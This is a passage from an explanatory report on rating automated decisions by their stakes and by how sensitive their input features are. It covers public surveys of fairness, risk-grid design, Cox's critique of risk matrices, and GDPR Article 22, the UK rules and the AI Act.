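| Education and school behaviour | High school grades | 2.70 | 71% |

Most participants rated five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten directly records race, sex or any other protected characteristic. Drug use, which would probably count as health data in Europe, ranked as the third fairest. High school grades are much less intimate but tied for least fair, presumably because people saw little connection between grades and bail.

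The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimated how each property affected the odds that somebody would call a feature fair. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point multiplying the odds by 2.47. If a participant was equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one more point of relevance would raise the probability of "fair" from 50% to 71%, and two points would raise it to 86%. An extra point multiplied the odds by 1.29 for causing a breach of bail, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for personal control. The odds were lower for features that people thought likely to cause a vicious cycle (0.84) and for private ones (0.95), though an extra point of privacy would lower a 50% probability only to about 49%.

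Neither of the two properties related to discrimination had a significant effect. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination, because the ten features were not chosen to test it openly. Participants also disagreed most about these two properties, so many may have been guessing. The strong effect of relevance needs some caution too. Calling a feature relevant "for making this decision" is close to calling it fair to use, so participants' two answers would tend to agree whatever their reasoning.

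A single model using the eight properties predicted whether a participant would call a feature fair, with 88% accuracy for the crowdworkers and 87% for the panel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which features have them. For example, two participants may agree that it is wrong to punish people for what they cannot control but disagree about whether a defendant can move out of a dangerous neighbourhood. Data on how often defendants manage to move could narrow such a disagreement. However, people disagreed particularly about causes, which are also hard for researchers to establish.

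Ratings depend partly on who gives them. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 329 Americans on the fairness of using eight features in bail decisions, this time including race, gender and age. Left-leaning participants generally rated the features as less fair to use than right-leaning participants did, but both groups ranked them in a similar order. Ratings also varied with personal experience related to bail decisions. As with the public's ratings of stakes, the order is safer to use than the scores. A regulator who set a cut-off at 4 out of 7 might ban a feature after surveying one group and allow it after surveying another.

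In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise which features mattered for judging whether a credit model's results were fair. Only age and gender were legally protected among the 20 features in the records, but participants also chose many others. They were deciding whose outcomes to check, so the study supports auditing outcomes by more features more directly than it supports banning more features.

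### One feature in two decisions

The same feature can be acceptable in one decision and objectionable in another. Gajavalli and colleagues tested this with 400 college and university students. Each student read about an AI system that either identifies students at risk of dropping out of a course or recommends job candidates. Both systems inferred personal attributes from sources such as online profiles and study records.

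The attributes were demographics, personality traits, emotional state, motivation, creativity and problem-solving, and physical or cognitive impairment. For each attribute, students rated how strongly they agreed that each of 14 possible harms would occur, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The harms included bias, stereotyping, wrong inference, loss of autonomy and stress.

Students expected almost all the harms from using demographics, emotional state or impairment, whichever system they had read about. They generally thought it harmful to use motivation and problem-solving to predict who would drop out, but not to choose whom to hire. An employer wants motivated people who can solve problems, so these attributes are close to what the hiring decision is meant to measure. A student whom software marks as unmotivated may fear that teachers will give up on her. The researchers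 did not test this explanation, but it fits the weight that the COMPAS participants gave to relevance.

The averages hide differences between groups. White students tended to disagree that motivation is an unreliable basis for predicting dropout (−0.26), while non-white students tended to agree (0.20). For hiring, the pattern reversed, with white students at 0.08 and non-white students at −0.33. The researchers suggest that non-white students distrust judgements of motivation in education because people have historically labelled them lazy. That explanation does not easily fit the reversal in hiring, and among several hundred such comparisons, a few odd results are to be expected by chance.

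Other evidence suggests that the type of decision matters less. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study by Albach and Wright that asked about features in bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. People's judgements were mostly consistent across the six. Both findings can be true if the type of decision matters mainly when it makes a feature a qualification. Problem-solving, for example, is a qualification for a job, but a friend's arrest record is not a qualification for a loan, a hospital bed or bail.

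### Regulating harm instead of data types

Results like these seem to support Solove's case for regulating by harm and risk. Solove accepts that some situations deserve more protection than others, but argues that nobody can tell which ones from the data alone. Gajavalli and colleagues retell his example of a religious leader, who may want everyone to know his faith but not want anyone to discriminate against him for it. He is helped by a rule against that discrimination, not by one that keeps his religion confidential.

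Their own results fit the example, as female students rated the use of demographics to predict dropout at 1.26 for stereotyping and only 0.55 for invasion of privacy. The European court's rulings also strengthen Solove's objection. He argued in January 2024 that inference already put most organisations in breach of the law, and the court's pharmacy judgment nine months later widened the category of sensitive data further.

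The categories may be less arbitrary than they look. Ohm surveyed dozens of laws and built a test for sensitivity from several factors. Under this test, legislators could keep the lists but would need to justify each entry, and could remove entries that fail. The findings of Gajavalli and colleagues also offer some support. Demographics, emotional state and impairment raised the most concern in both decisions, and two of the three largely overlap with the legal lists. A regulator can therefore partly judge likely harm from the type of data.

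A second, practical reply is that a list of sensitive features, though crude, can be applied before anyone has been hurt. Anyone who reads an application form can see whether it asks about religion, but the harm from using the answer may appear only years later, in the records of people the lender refused. A harm test also leaves the first assessment to the institution, which has an interest in finding no harm.

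Solove's approach also needs a way to measure harm, and the student survey offers one. The 14 ratings rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor explained between 50% and 66% of the variation, so the researchers propose adding them into a total. This may be too simple, because someone who dislikes the whole idea of the system could agree with all 14 statements without thinking about each one. Solove (2026), answering a critique by María Angel and Ryan Calo, defends his view that privacy is a group of related but different things. A single total would hide which of them had gone wrong, and a job candidate who faces harassment needs a different remedy from one who receives an inconsistent decision.

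### One rating for many features

A system with ten features needs a rule for combining their ratings into one. The COMPAS survey shows that the combined rating depends heavily on the rule. Subtracting each mean fairness score from 8 gives a sensitivity score from 1 (least objectionable) to 7 (most objectionable).

| Rule | Calculation | Sensitivity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst feature | 8 − 2.70 (education, or social life) | 5.30 |
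| Average of all ten | 8 − 4.09 | 3.91 |
| Most influential feature, if that is the defendant's criminal history | 8 − 6.37 | 1.63 |

The same tool could therefore count as sensitive, middling or unobjectionable. Nothing about the questionnaire has changed between the rows.

Averaging is flawed because a developer can lower the score by adding harmless features. Adding four questions as acceptable as the one about current charges would lower the average from 3.91 to 3.26, even though defendants would still have to report their school grades.

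Rating a system by its most influential feature is difficult because influence is hard to measure in complex models, even though a feature that hardly moves the score seems to matter less. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) point out that the common methods for measuring influence often contradict one another and that none is definitive. Influence also varies between groups of people. When they trained a model on COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years, the number of prior offences had substantially more influence for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. A developer who reported only the average influence would miss this. Removing the number of prior offences narrowed the gap in errors somewhat but made the model noticeably less accurate.

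A feature with little influence overall can still decide the outcome for an individual, as the two-point gap between men and women can in the invented credit scorecard.

The worst-feature rule avoids these problems and resembles Article 9, under which one item of special category data is enough to bring in the stricter rules. But it gives the same rating to a questionnaire with one objectionable question as to one full of them. A system with hundreds of features will almost always contain one that people dislike, so nearly every large system would end up at the top of the scale. An institution could reduce this problem by reporting both the worst score and the number of features that exceed a chosen level.

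The rule at least gives developers a sensible incentive, because they can lower the rating by dropping the worst question but not by adding harmless ones. The remaining features may still reveal the same information, so developers also have to test how well those features together predict each protected characteristic.

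## How the two ratings are combined in a grid

Once an institution has one score for the stakes of a decision and another for the sensitivity of its features, it can combine them in a grid, a two-way classification with one rating on each axis. The cell in which a decision lands determines what the institution must disclose. Building a grid takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit to rate, which may be a whole domain such as credit, a software system, or one deployment of that system.
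2. Score the unit on each axis.
3. Set cut-offs that divide each axis into levels.
4. Choose a rule for combining the two ratings into a class.
5. Attach duties to each class.

Scoring takes the most work, but the other choices can just as easily move a decision to a different class. The order also matters, because an institution that sets its cut-offs after seeing the scores can shift a boundary to keep a favoured project out of the strictest class.

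### Choosing the unit

Rating a whole domain takes the least work, but "credit" includes both a mortgage and a small increase in a card limit. Rating a software system is more precise, although customers may use the same software for very different purposes. One court could use a prediction of missed hearings to choose which defendants get a text reminder, and another could use it to decide who stays in jail.

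Several papers from 2026 support rating the deployment rather than the product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that high-risk status under the AI Act depends on the area of application, not the technology, so a provider has to ask what its customers will use the software for. A customer who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a clause excluding high-risk uses does not count if the provider's own materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

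Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) reach a similar position by considering disclosure in *Transparency as Answerability*, which studies a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to introduce. A candidate who asks why she was rejected is asking about a process that includes the other candidates, the selection criteria and what the recruiter did with the score. Nobody can answer her from the software alone, and a good accuracy or fairness result for the model does not show that the hiring process is accurate or fair. Their argument is about transparency, not risk classes, but if it is right, a rating of the software cannot determine what the candidate should be told.

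The audience can also change the class. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, discuss the YouTube feature that automatically plays a suggested next video. Adults can reject a bad suggestion but toddlers cannot, so they would require much more transparency where the viewers are small children, even though the software and its data are the same.

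Rating every deployment takes a lot of work. A vendor with 500 customers would need 500 ratings, many of them by small organisations that know little about the software. The vendor could rate feature sensitivity, since it knows the inputs, and each customer could rate the stakes. This fails when customers add their own data, as a bank does when it combines the vendor's score with its own records of a person's spending.

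### Choosing a rule

Four rules for combining the ratings are common, and they differ in how they treat a decision that is high on only one axis. Suppose both axes run from 1 to 5.

The simplest rule divides each axis into high and low, which produces four cells. It keeps the ratings separate, so an institution can attach different duties to the two mixed cells. For example, it might offer an appeal where the stakes are high but the data are ordinary, and a chance to opt out where the data are sensitive but the stakes are low. The rule does not rank the two mixed cells, which is a problem for a regulator deciding which systems to inspect first.

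Another rule takes the higher of the two ratings, so that a high score on either axis brings in the strict duties. The *NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024), from the government of New South Wales, Australia, applies similar logic to a set of screening questions, including whether a system triggers real-world actions with more than negligible effects and whether it automates a critical step in a decision. One "yes" is enough to mark the use as potentially at elevated risk. Such a rule rarely misses a serious case but puts many mild ones in the top class.

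Multiplying the two scores gives a single number, but a low score on one axis can offset a high score on the other. A decision with stakes of 5 and sensitivity of 1 scores 5, while one with stakes of 2 and sensitivity of 3 scores 6. A tool that jails people using unobjectionable features would therefore rank below one that awards shopping discounts using somewhat objectionable ones.

An institution can also test one axis first and apply the other only to the decisions that pass. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that UK data protection law has worked roughly this way since an amendment in 2025. The rules on fully automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Among those, the law prohibits automation, with exceptions, only if the decision uses special category data. It permits the rest with safeguards, including a right to contest the decision.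 Most predictions of reoffending are permitted because criminal records are not special category data, even though few decisions have higher stakes.

Designers who attach duties to the classes can go wrong by assuming that a higher class just needs more information. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, each about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for older people. Participants could ask questions before deciding whether the system should be adopted. Those who saw high risks asked why anybody intended to use it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The sample is small, but it suggests that institutions may leave the main question unanswered if they respond to high stakes by publishing more technical detail.

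### Published grids

The most developed published scheme comes from Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (2022). They start from agency theory, which studies what can go wrong when one party relies on another to act in its interest. Here the decision subject relies on an automated system and the people who run it. Agency loss is the gap between how the system behaves and how it would behave if it met the subject's legitimate expectations. For example, a job applicant can legitimately expect the software not to mark her down for being a woman, though not that she will be hired.

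One axis of the grid shows the harm that agency loss could cause, which depends on what the system decides and how many people it affects. The other shows the scope for agency loss, which grows if people cannot switch to another provider, if they cannot judge the results for themselves, if the system is complex enough to behave unpredictably, or if no human checks its decisions. The grid has five classes, from the mildest corner to the most serious.

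| Class | Harm and scope for agency loss | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both negligible | Choosing clothes for a customer, who can return them | None, or very few, because customers can switch |
| 1 | Small harms that add up, with some scope | Placing adverts in search results | Basic disclosure, and tests that compare inputs with outputs |
| 2 | Significant harm, notable scope | Selecting job applicants | Tests that the system meets its objectives, such as a fairness requirement |
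| 3 | Severe harm, notable scope | Diagnosing breast cancer from scans | Full audit and traceable decisions, possibly with interpretable models only |
| 4 | Intolerable harm, considerable scope | Lethal autonomous weapons, though this is disputed | No use of the system |

Krafft and colleagues put recruitment in Class 2 because they consider the harm unacceptable but "not existentially severe". They do not assign bail to a class, but they discuss predictions of reoffending under Class 3 and note that regulators cannot easily decide how much worse it is to detain somebody wrongly than to release somebody wrongly. Credit might belong above recruitment, since the 2019 report by Krafft and Zweig describes the harm of a wrong credit score as existential for someone who then cannot build a home. Neither work assigns exam grading to a class.

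The 2019 report has a slightly different second axis, the chance of getting a second assessment from a competing provider or a person. Some German states check tax returns automatically and have no competitors, but a taxpayer who objects can have an official look again. The report's duties are also more concrete, and each class includes the duties of the classes below it. From Class 1, operators must name the quality measure and learning method they use, explain how the output feeds into the decision, and let outsiders test the system. From Class 2, they must also list the input features and let auditors recompute the quality figures. The list is meant partly to reveal whether the system uses sex, age or an obvious proxy. Disclosure in this scheme therefore helps to uncover feature sensitivity, which does not affect how much operators must disclose.

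Krafft and colleagues set no hard thresholds between classes because they think tolerance for risk is partly a question of values. This avoids false precision but means two regulators could class the same system differently. The earlier report proposes a workshop in which everyone with an important interest agrees on a system's place in the grid. It acknowledges that viewpoints differ, and that the Chinese government would rate its planned citizen score as much less harmful than a democratic state would. The result will therefore depend on who attends, and defendants and rejected applicants are harder to bring in than software companies.

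The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) describes a different grid, proposed by researchers at the Berlin institute and the German research centre DFKI. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had ranked systems on a single scale by the severity and probability of harm. The researchers considered one scale too crude and separated two sources of risk. Application-related risk comes from what the system is used for. System-related risk comes from the algorithm, the model or the training data, and it rises if the results are biased, if people cannot understand them, or if the system keeps learning while in use. Each position on the grid is green, yellow or red.

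A dating app has high system-related risk because its results are hard to interpret, but low application-related risk because people choose to use it and, according to the researchers, need not fear physical or financial damage. It is therefore green. COMPAS in bail decisions is red because the state imposes it on defendants and studies found distorted results. The researchers suggest that a version with far fewer than its 137 parameters could be less biased and easier to understand, which might move it to yellow. The application-related risk would not change, since defendants could still lose their freedom.

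System-related risk is the closest published concept to feature sensitivity, but the dating app example shows that the two differ considerably. A dating app normally holds its users' sexual orientation, which is special category data, so many people would rate its features as highly sensitive. That information does not directly affect the app's colour in the Weizenbaum matrix.

Other grids pair something like stakes with other properties. *Appendix D* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, pairs the risks of AI in courts and prisons with the opportunities, such as better decisions or fewer unwarranted disparities. MIT CISR, a business research centre, interviewed 27 executives for a matrix of risk against ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. *AI Mismatches* (2025) offers design teams a set of matrices, including some for judging how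 well a model is likely to perform and how severe its errors would be. The *Threshold assessment* from Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency rates risks by likelihood and consequence, and the sensitivity of the data is only one of those risks.

No published grid seems to rate credit, bail, recruitment and exam grading by both stakes and feature sensitivity. The two ratings come from separate literatures, and researchers who classify decisions tend to stay within one. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, sorts decision tasks by risk, required expertise, subjectivity and whether the AI imitates human judgement or discovers new patterns. It includes bail but does not sort tasks by how objectionable their inputs are.

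### Placing the four domains

The scores below are provisional and depend on the system assumed in each domain. Both axes run from 1 to 5, and each system's sensitivity score is that of its most objectionable feature.

| Domain | Assumed system | Stakes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A lender scores mortgage applicants on income, payment history and address | 4 | 3 |
| Bail | A judge consults a score from a questionnaire like COMPAS | 5 | 4 |
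| Recruitment | One employer uses software to rank CVs | 3 | 4 |
| Exam grading | Software marks a final school exam from the written answers alone | 4 | 2 |

Bail has the highest stakes because detention is irreversible and the defendant has no alternative. A wrong mortgage refusal or exam grade is serious but sometimes correctable, and a rejected candidate can apply to other employers. Respondents to the public survey by Meyer and colleagues also rated résumé screening below loans and college admissions.

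The sensitivity score for bail comes from the COMPAS survey, in which the worst feature scored 5.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The other three scores are judgements. An address can be a proxy for ethnicity. A CV contains a name and perhaps a career break, which can reveal ethnicity and sex. Written answers are what the exam is supposed to assess, but their style may show that a student grew up speaking another language. None of the systems scores 5, which would mean using something like race itself.

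The next table applies different rules and cut-offs to these scores. "Strict" means that the decision attracts the strictest duties.

| Rule | Credit | Bail | Recruitment | Exam grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells, high from 4 | High stakes only | Both high | High sensitivity only | High stakes only |
| Four cells, high from 3 | Both high | Both high | Both high | High stakes only |
| Higher of the two, strict from 4 | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
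| Product, strict from 12 | Strict (12) | Strict (20) | Strict (12) | Not strict (8) |
| Product, strict from 16 | Not strict | Strict | Not strict | Not strict |
| Stakes of at least 4, then sensitivity of at least 3 | Strict | Strict | Not strict | Not strict |

Only bail gets the strictest treatment under every rule. Exam grading gets it only when the treatment is based on the higher of the two ratings, even though a wrong grade can change a student's life. Multiplying the two ratings gives the same result for credit and recruitment, so which of them gets strict duties depends on the cut-offs for each rating. Under the last rule, requiring a sensitivity of at least 4 and stakes of at least 3 would give strict duties to recruitment instead of credit.

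Small changes to the scores have similar effects. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, sorts uses into tiers by severity of harm and puts both recruitment and legal judgment in the top tier. If recruitment's stakes rose to 4, the product of its two ratings would reach 16 and it would join bail in the strict class under every rule. *HALF* rates education lower, partly because students meet many teachers and assessments besides any one AI system. This reasoning suits a tutoring program better than a final exam, which a student may sit only once. If exam grading were still given stakes of 3, it would be low on both axes at a cut-off of 4.

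Even bail's position in the grid depends on the software a court uses. According to a presentation on the New Mexico Legislature's website, the Public Safety Assessment, a points system for pretrial decisions with public weights, uses a defendant's criminal record and age but not race, gender, employment or education. Age is probably its most contentious feature, and it might score 3 because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. Multiplied by the stakes rating, that would give 15, just below the higher cut-off. A court could therefore avoid the strictest duties by changing its software, even though defendants would still face jail. An institution that finds this unacceptable should not let low sensitivity offset high stakes.

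### Cox's results on risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known criticism of such grids. It examines matrices that combine the frequency and severity of a hazard into a level of risk. Organisations use these matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction.

The cells are often too coarse. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The Australian government's matrix has five levels on each axis, but 11 of its 25 cells are "medium". It gives an almost certain but insignificant harm the same rating as a rare but severe one.

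A matrix can also rank two hazards the wrong way round. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would arguably give both the top rating for frequency, but rate the small spill as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical. That makes the first leak a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

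The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the graver a harm is, the less often it happens. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A hazard that is high on both axes is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and the rest are medium. Cox considers hazards for which

p = 0.75 − s

where p is the probability, s is the severity and the true risk is p × s. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 has the same probability, so the matrix rates it low, and its true risk is 0.141. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but its true risk is only 0.065. Every "low" hazard on this line has a risk of at least 0.125 and every "medium" one has less. The matrix gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. Eight to Late (2009), a blog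 that explains Cox's paper, notes that negative correlations are common in practice, because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones.

Cox's minimum condition for a useful matrix, weak consistency, is that every hazard in the top category must carry more risk than every hazard in the bottom one. A top cell therefore can never share an edge with a bottom cell. Risk varies along the shared edge, so some hazards just inside the bottom cell would carry more risk than others just inside the top one. The Australian matrix meets this requirement because "medium" cells always separate "high" from "low".

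These results assume that each hazard has a true risk to check the matrix against. A grid of stakes and sensitivity has no equivalent, because nobody can measure the stakes of a bail decision multiplied by the offensiveness of a question about friends' arrests. Since there is no correct ranking to compare it with, the grid cannot do worse than chance in Cox's sense.

The problem of coarse cells applies fully here. With a cut-off of 3, the mortgage decision and the bail questionnaire fall in the same cell, although bail scores higher on both stakes and feature sensitivity.

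Multiplying the two scores can also reverse rankings, because the numbers from 1 to 5 only record an order, and a 4 need not be twice as serious as a 2. In the worked example, recruitment scores 3 × 4 = 12 and exam grading 4 × 2 = 8. If each step in stakes is three times as serious as the last, the five levels are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. Recruitment then scores 9 × 4 = 36 and exam grading 27 × 2 = 54. The ranking reverses even though the order of the two decisions on stakes and on feature sensitivity has not changed.

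A negative correlation would also be a problem. If grave decisions mostly used ordinary data and trivial ones mostly used sensitive data, nearly every decision would land in one of the mixed cells, high on one axis and low on the other, and the four-cell rule does not rank those. Without any assumption about weights, the only safe comparison between cells is that a decision high on both axes outranks one low on both, which is the counterpart of weak consistency.

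### Whether the axes are independent

The two axes of a grid need to measure different things, but the ratings that institutions use can mix stakes with sensitivity. *HALF* justifies the severe rating for recruitment partly by saying that discriminatory screening perpetuates inequality. Suppose an assessor has scored the sensitivity of CV ranking at 4 because names and career breaks make discrimination possible. If the assessor then followed *HALF*, they would raise the stakes from 3 to 4 because of discrimination. This would count the same concern twice and raise the product from 12 to 16. Assessors can avoid this by rating stakes by what a person loses from a wrong decision, whatever caused the error.

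A feature's sensitivity also depends on the decision, but mostly on the decision's subject and not on its seriousness. Problem-solving ability, for example, is relevant to a job whether the job pays well or badly. The study by Albach and Wright found mostly consistent judgements of features across six kinds of decision, which gives some support to treating the axes as separate. However, all six, from bail to unemployment aid, were fairly serious, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would accept the same features more readily when little is at stake.

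Even if the two axes measure different things, they may be correlated across an institution's systems. Higher stakes can raise sensitivity, because a lender has more reason to collect data for a mortgage than for a small overdraft, and collecting more data usually means that the most sensitive feature is more sensitive. Higher stakes can also lower sensitivity, because legislators often restrict the features that serious decisions may use, as with race in American lending. An institution can find out which effect is stronger by scoring all its systems and counting how many fall in each cell. If almost all are high on both axes or low on both, the second rating adds little to the first. If most are high on one axis and low on the other, the duties attached to those mixed cells matter more than any other choice in the grid.

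## Laws that combine the consequence of a decision with the kind of data used

EU and UK data protection law already works much like a grid of stakes and feature sensitivity. It restricts automated decisions that have serious consequences, and restricts them further if they use special category data. The EU's AI Act instead combines the seriousness of a use with whether the system profiles people. Colorado's new law depends on the consequences and on how much the software influenced the decision, but not on the kind of data.

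### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, which explain the articles, give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without human intervention. Although the article is worded as a right, it bans such decisions even if nobody objects. An institution can make one only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

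Article 22(4) narrows these exceptions when the decision uses special category data. The institution then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, and in both cases it must have suitable safeguards in place.

| Effect of the automated decision | Ordinary personal data | Special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22 does not apply, but Article 9 still requires an exception |
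| Legal or similarly significant | Ban, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent | Ban, with exceptions only for explicit consent and substantial public interest |

The film service that bases its suggestions on customers' sexual orientation falls in the top right cell, so it would almost certainly need their explicit consent.

Each axis has only one cut-off, so a refused credit card and a refused mortgage can fall in the same row. A model that uses an applicant's sex or criminal record stays in the left column, because neither is special category data. The EU court's rulings on inferred data can move a decision into the right column. For example, a lender whose model uses card payments might no longer be able to rely on the contract exception.

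Article 22 also depends on whether a person makes the decision, which neither axis measures. A recruiter who reads a software ranking and rejects the candidates at the bottom has made the decision herself, so the article does not apply. The same would be true of a judge who consults a risk score before detaining a defendant, although a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice. The EU's top court has extended the article to some credit scores by treating the scores themselves as decisions.

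Some human involvement is only nominal, as when a clerk confirms an automated refusal every minute. European data protection authorities do not accept a token check as human involvement, but a rejected applicant can rarely find out how long the clerk spent. An institution can therefore be tempted to add a clerk to avoid Article 22, even though the stakes and the features stay the same.

When Article 22 applies, the institution must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Using special category data makes a decision harder to automate, but it does not entitle the person to a fuller explanation.

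### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. The November proposal would have reworded Article 22 of the GDPR to state when institutions may automate significant decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to face one. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described this as a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

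The Commission also wanted to settle a dispute about when automated decisions are necessary for a contract. A loan officer could decide on almost any loan, so one can argue that automation is never strictly necessary. Under the proposal, a lender could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

Member states resisted the new structure but not the point about contracts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the governments' first compromise appeared to have dropped the new structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, again begins with the right not to be subject to an automated decision and keeps the stricter rule for special category data. Its recital on Article 22 still lets a lender automate a decision that a person could have made, but the lender should use the least intrusive of several equally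 effective automated methods.

The same draft would use both ratings to decide when businesses must give their customers information. A business with a direct and simple relationship to its customers, such as a craftsman, would not have to tell them what they probably already know. It would lose this exemption if it handled special category data or criminal records, or if it made automated decisions covered by Article 22. Either sensitive data or a serious decision is enough to remove the exemption, as under the rule that takes the higher of two ratings.

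EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not adopted one by then, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, so the existing Article 22 still applies. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists the main GDPR changes in the governments' position, which concern pseudonymised data, biometric checks and AI training. Automated decisions are not on the list, which suggests that any change to Article 22 is modest. In the Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

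### Articles 22A to 22D in the United Kingdom

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They came into force on 5 February 2026 (according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026) and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that rest even partly on special category data. The institution needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and if it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. For all significant automated decisions, Article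 22C requires the institution to give people information about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on these points, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

| Effect of the automated decision | Ordinary personal data | Special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Articles 22A to 22D impose no duties | Articles 22A to 22D impose no duties, but Article 9 still requires an exception |
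| Legal or similarly significant | Allowed, with safeguards | Ban, with exceptions for explicit consent and substantial public interest, plus safeguards |

The UK rules differ from the GDPR mainly in the bottom left cell, which includes lenders that score mortgages on income and payment history. Under the GDPR, such a lender must have an exception before it automates the decision. In the UK it can go ahead without one, and an applicant who thinks the result is wrong has to contest it. This works well for applicants who know their rights and have time to use them, but does little for those who assume the computer is right.

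The change also makes it more important whether data counts as sensitive. The UK lender needs explicit consent or a public interest if card payments count as health data, but not otherwise. The EU court's rulings on inferred data came after Brexit, so British courts can take them into account but do not have to follow them.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Its advice on meaningful human involvement will be important, because a lender that uses a genuine human reviewer is exempt from both the restriction on special category data in Article 22B and the safeguards in Article 22C. Article 9 would still apply to the special category data.

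### Profiling and explanations in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, because it cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). The high-risk classification does not depend on whether the system uses special category data.

Profiling, as in the GDPR, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

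| Use of the system | No profiling | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex III | Not high-risk by this route | Not high-risk by this route |
| In Annex III | High-risk, unless the provider shows that Article 6(3) applies | Always high-risk |

The profiling criterion depends on what a system does with data, regardless of how sensitive the data are. Software that predicts from job histories which candidates will leave within a year is profiling, even if it only informs a recruiter's decision and uses only data that candidates would not mind disclosing. The advantage over a list of sensitive data is that developers cannot avoid the criterion by replacing a listed feature with a proxy.

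It can still be hard to tell whether a system is exempt. One of the Act's examples of an exempt system is software that flags departures from a teacher's usual grading, but this software analyses how an identifiable teacher behaves at work, which looks very much like profiling. The profiling rule would therefore remove the exemption unless officials treat the grading pattern as a fact about the grades rather than the teacher.

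Article 86 fills part of the gap that Article 22 leaves by giving people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

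The decision need not be solely automated, so a decision by a recruiter who reads a ranking is covered. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Candidates probably cannot make much use of it before 2 December 2027, when the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III start to apply.

### Testing for bias with restricted data

A law that restricts data on ethnicity to protect people also makes discrimination harder to detect. The hypothetical lender that approved 72% of group A and 52% of group B could not have found that gap from addresses alone.

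Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was meant to resolve this by letting providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the rule to a new Article 4a. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the processing must be strictly necessary, and providers can use special category data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The original article also limited access and re-use, barred providers from passing the data on, and required them to delete it once they had corrected the bias.

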